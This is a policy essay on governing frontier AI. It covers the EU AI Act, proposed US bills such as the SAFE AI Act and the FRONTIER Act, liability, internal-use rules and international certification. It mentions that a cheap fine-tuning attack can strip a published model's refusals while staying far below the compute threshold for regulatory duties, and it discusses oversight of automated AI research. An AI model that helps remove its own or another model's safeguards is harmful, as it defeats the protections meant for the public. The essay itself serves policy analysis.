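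The duty works until a provider publishes a model's weights, but has little effect afterwards. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, and the provider of a hosted model can comply by switching it off. A provider that has published the weights can delete its own copy and pay its fine, but thousands of copies will remain on other people's disks.

The Act also does little to regulate people who remove the safeguards from a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took roughly 10¹⁹ operations on a small model. On a model with a hundred times as many weights, it would take about 10²¹, less than a thousandth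 of the amount that triggers those duties. A person who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result is therefore unlikely to owe any duty under Article 55.

A regulator has to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, and the tests have to cover what the model can do after an attacker has fine-tuned it. If the developer publishes from a country that requires no tests, other countries can still punish companies that build products on the model, but they cannot keep the weights out.

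### Filters and liability

Output-side safety rules also apply only once a model is finished. A filter that screens requests and answers for dangerous material protects only people who use the model through the developer's own service, and engineers testing a model internally often need to run it without the filter.

Liability for incidents has a wider reach because harm triggers it, whether or not the model has been released. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If country A had such a rule, the hospital could sue there, where the company has its money, and avoid the difficulty of enforcing a foreign judgment. The company would also have a reason to take precautions in March, before anything had gone wrong.

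Liability deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer worth $100 billion might consider an experiment worth $500 million to it, with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice what the experiment is worth, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, so it goes ahead. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, although insurers can also pay only so much and would have little past experience for setting a price. For the largest harms, a government has to act before the damage occurs.

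### Acting before release

Advocates of earlier intervention have begun to ask explicitly for rules on internal use. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. The groups want the audits to be mandatory and independent.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in that direction. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it on its own projects, so in the hospital example they would have arrived in January. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as giving CAISI the power to ban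 fully automated AI research. A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

A government could also require approval before training begins. This is the earliest point at which it can intervene, but safety is hardest to judge then because there is no model to test. The regulator would have to rely on the planned computation, results from earlier models and the developer's arrangements for containing the new one.

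Rules on internal use have the same territorial weakness as copyright. They apply where the developer works, so a developer could in theory move its internal work to a country without them. But moving a frontier laboratory's computers and engineers costs far more than moving a crawler, and the United States controls the export of the chips that the laboratory would need abroad. An American rule on internal deployment would therefore be harder to escape than a British rule on copying, at least while the best chips remain under American control.

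International certification would deal with countries that have no rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies countries and leaves individual companies to their governments. It would set standards for overseeing AI and check whether each country's regulator enforces them. Participating countries would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods had AI in their supply chain, and could stop selling those countries inputs such as advanced chips. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

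Aviation already works partly this way. American authorities assess whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States. This gives the country a reason to improve its regulator even without complaints from its own passengers.

Under such a scheme, country A would have to supervise its developers' internal use or its exporters would suffer. This addresses the hospital's problem better than a release rule does, because the condition depends on how A governs, whether or not the model is on sale. The scheme follows the logic of the patent rule on imports, but without the need to trace each product to an unlawful act.

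At the border, however, officials again have to trace which products were made with AI. If an engineer in an uncertified country uses an AI model to design a pump, the pump looks like any other. Customs officers could refuse all pumps from that country, which would be easy to enforce but would also punish manufacturers that use no AI. They could ask for a declaration, which a manufacturer could falsify. Refusing AI services would be more practical, since buyers usually know when they are buying one, but it would miss much of what models used inside companies produce.

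A certifying organisation can also put more pressure on a small country that depends on exports to larger ones than on the United States or China. If either of those two failed the assessment, the countries refusing its goods would suffer too, and many would find a reason to certify it.

### Cost, sovereignty and power

Opponents of mandatory evaluation point to its cost, especially for small companies. The FRONTIER Act's supporters reply that it covers only developers that spend heavily on AI research. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents this limit as a way to spare smaller innovators the paperwork. The reply answers the concern about paperwork, but it doesn't address small companies that reach dangerous capabilities cheaply a year or two after the leaders.

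A more serious objection is that regulators may not have reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules and concluded that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not exist yet. A regulator that must approve models without reliable tests will either delay harmless ones or officially approve dangerous ones.

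Supporters can answer that nobody will develop the methods without a deadline, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues think this delay is the bill's biggest problem. If training methods keep becoming six times more efficient each year, a developer will need about a fifteenth of the computation to reach the same capability by then. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but they would help only if someone had noticed the danger.

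Rättzén objected to applying European copyright standards to copying in Singapore mainly on grounds of sovereignty. That objection is weaker for safety rules, because a country that tolerates careless testing puts people elsewhere at risk without giving them a say. This does not settle who should write the standards, though, and a certification body run by a few rich countries would impose its rules on many countries that had no part in drafting them.

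The same issue arises between American states. Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman, praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform rules instead of a patchwork across fifty states. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". A company will have to meet several standards at once, which costs more, but a weak federal law will not override a strong one in California.

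Better drafting helps least with the objection about power. An official who decides which models may be released can favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Evaluators inside a laboratory would also give the government a close view of the strongest systems, and it might want those systems for itself. Licensing can entrench companies that already know how to get a licence.

The bills divide this power differently. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts leave testing to independent organisations, which keeps officials further from the models but makes the results depend on who chooses and pays the testers. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process. A high legal bar for blocking a model, as in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, would protect companies better. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft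 could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

Leaving internal use unregulated also concentrates power. A company that keeps its best model to itself has a capability that its competitors, customers and government lack, and its own managers decide what the outside world learns about it. Requiring disclosure is the least burdensome remedy, and it doesn't give any official a veto. California's rule on internal use is the closest existing example, but it relies on summaries from the developers themselves.
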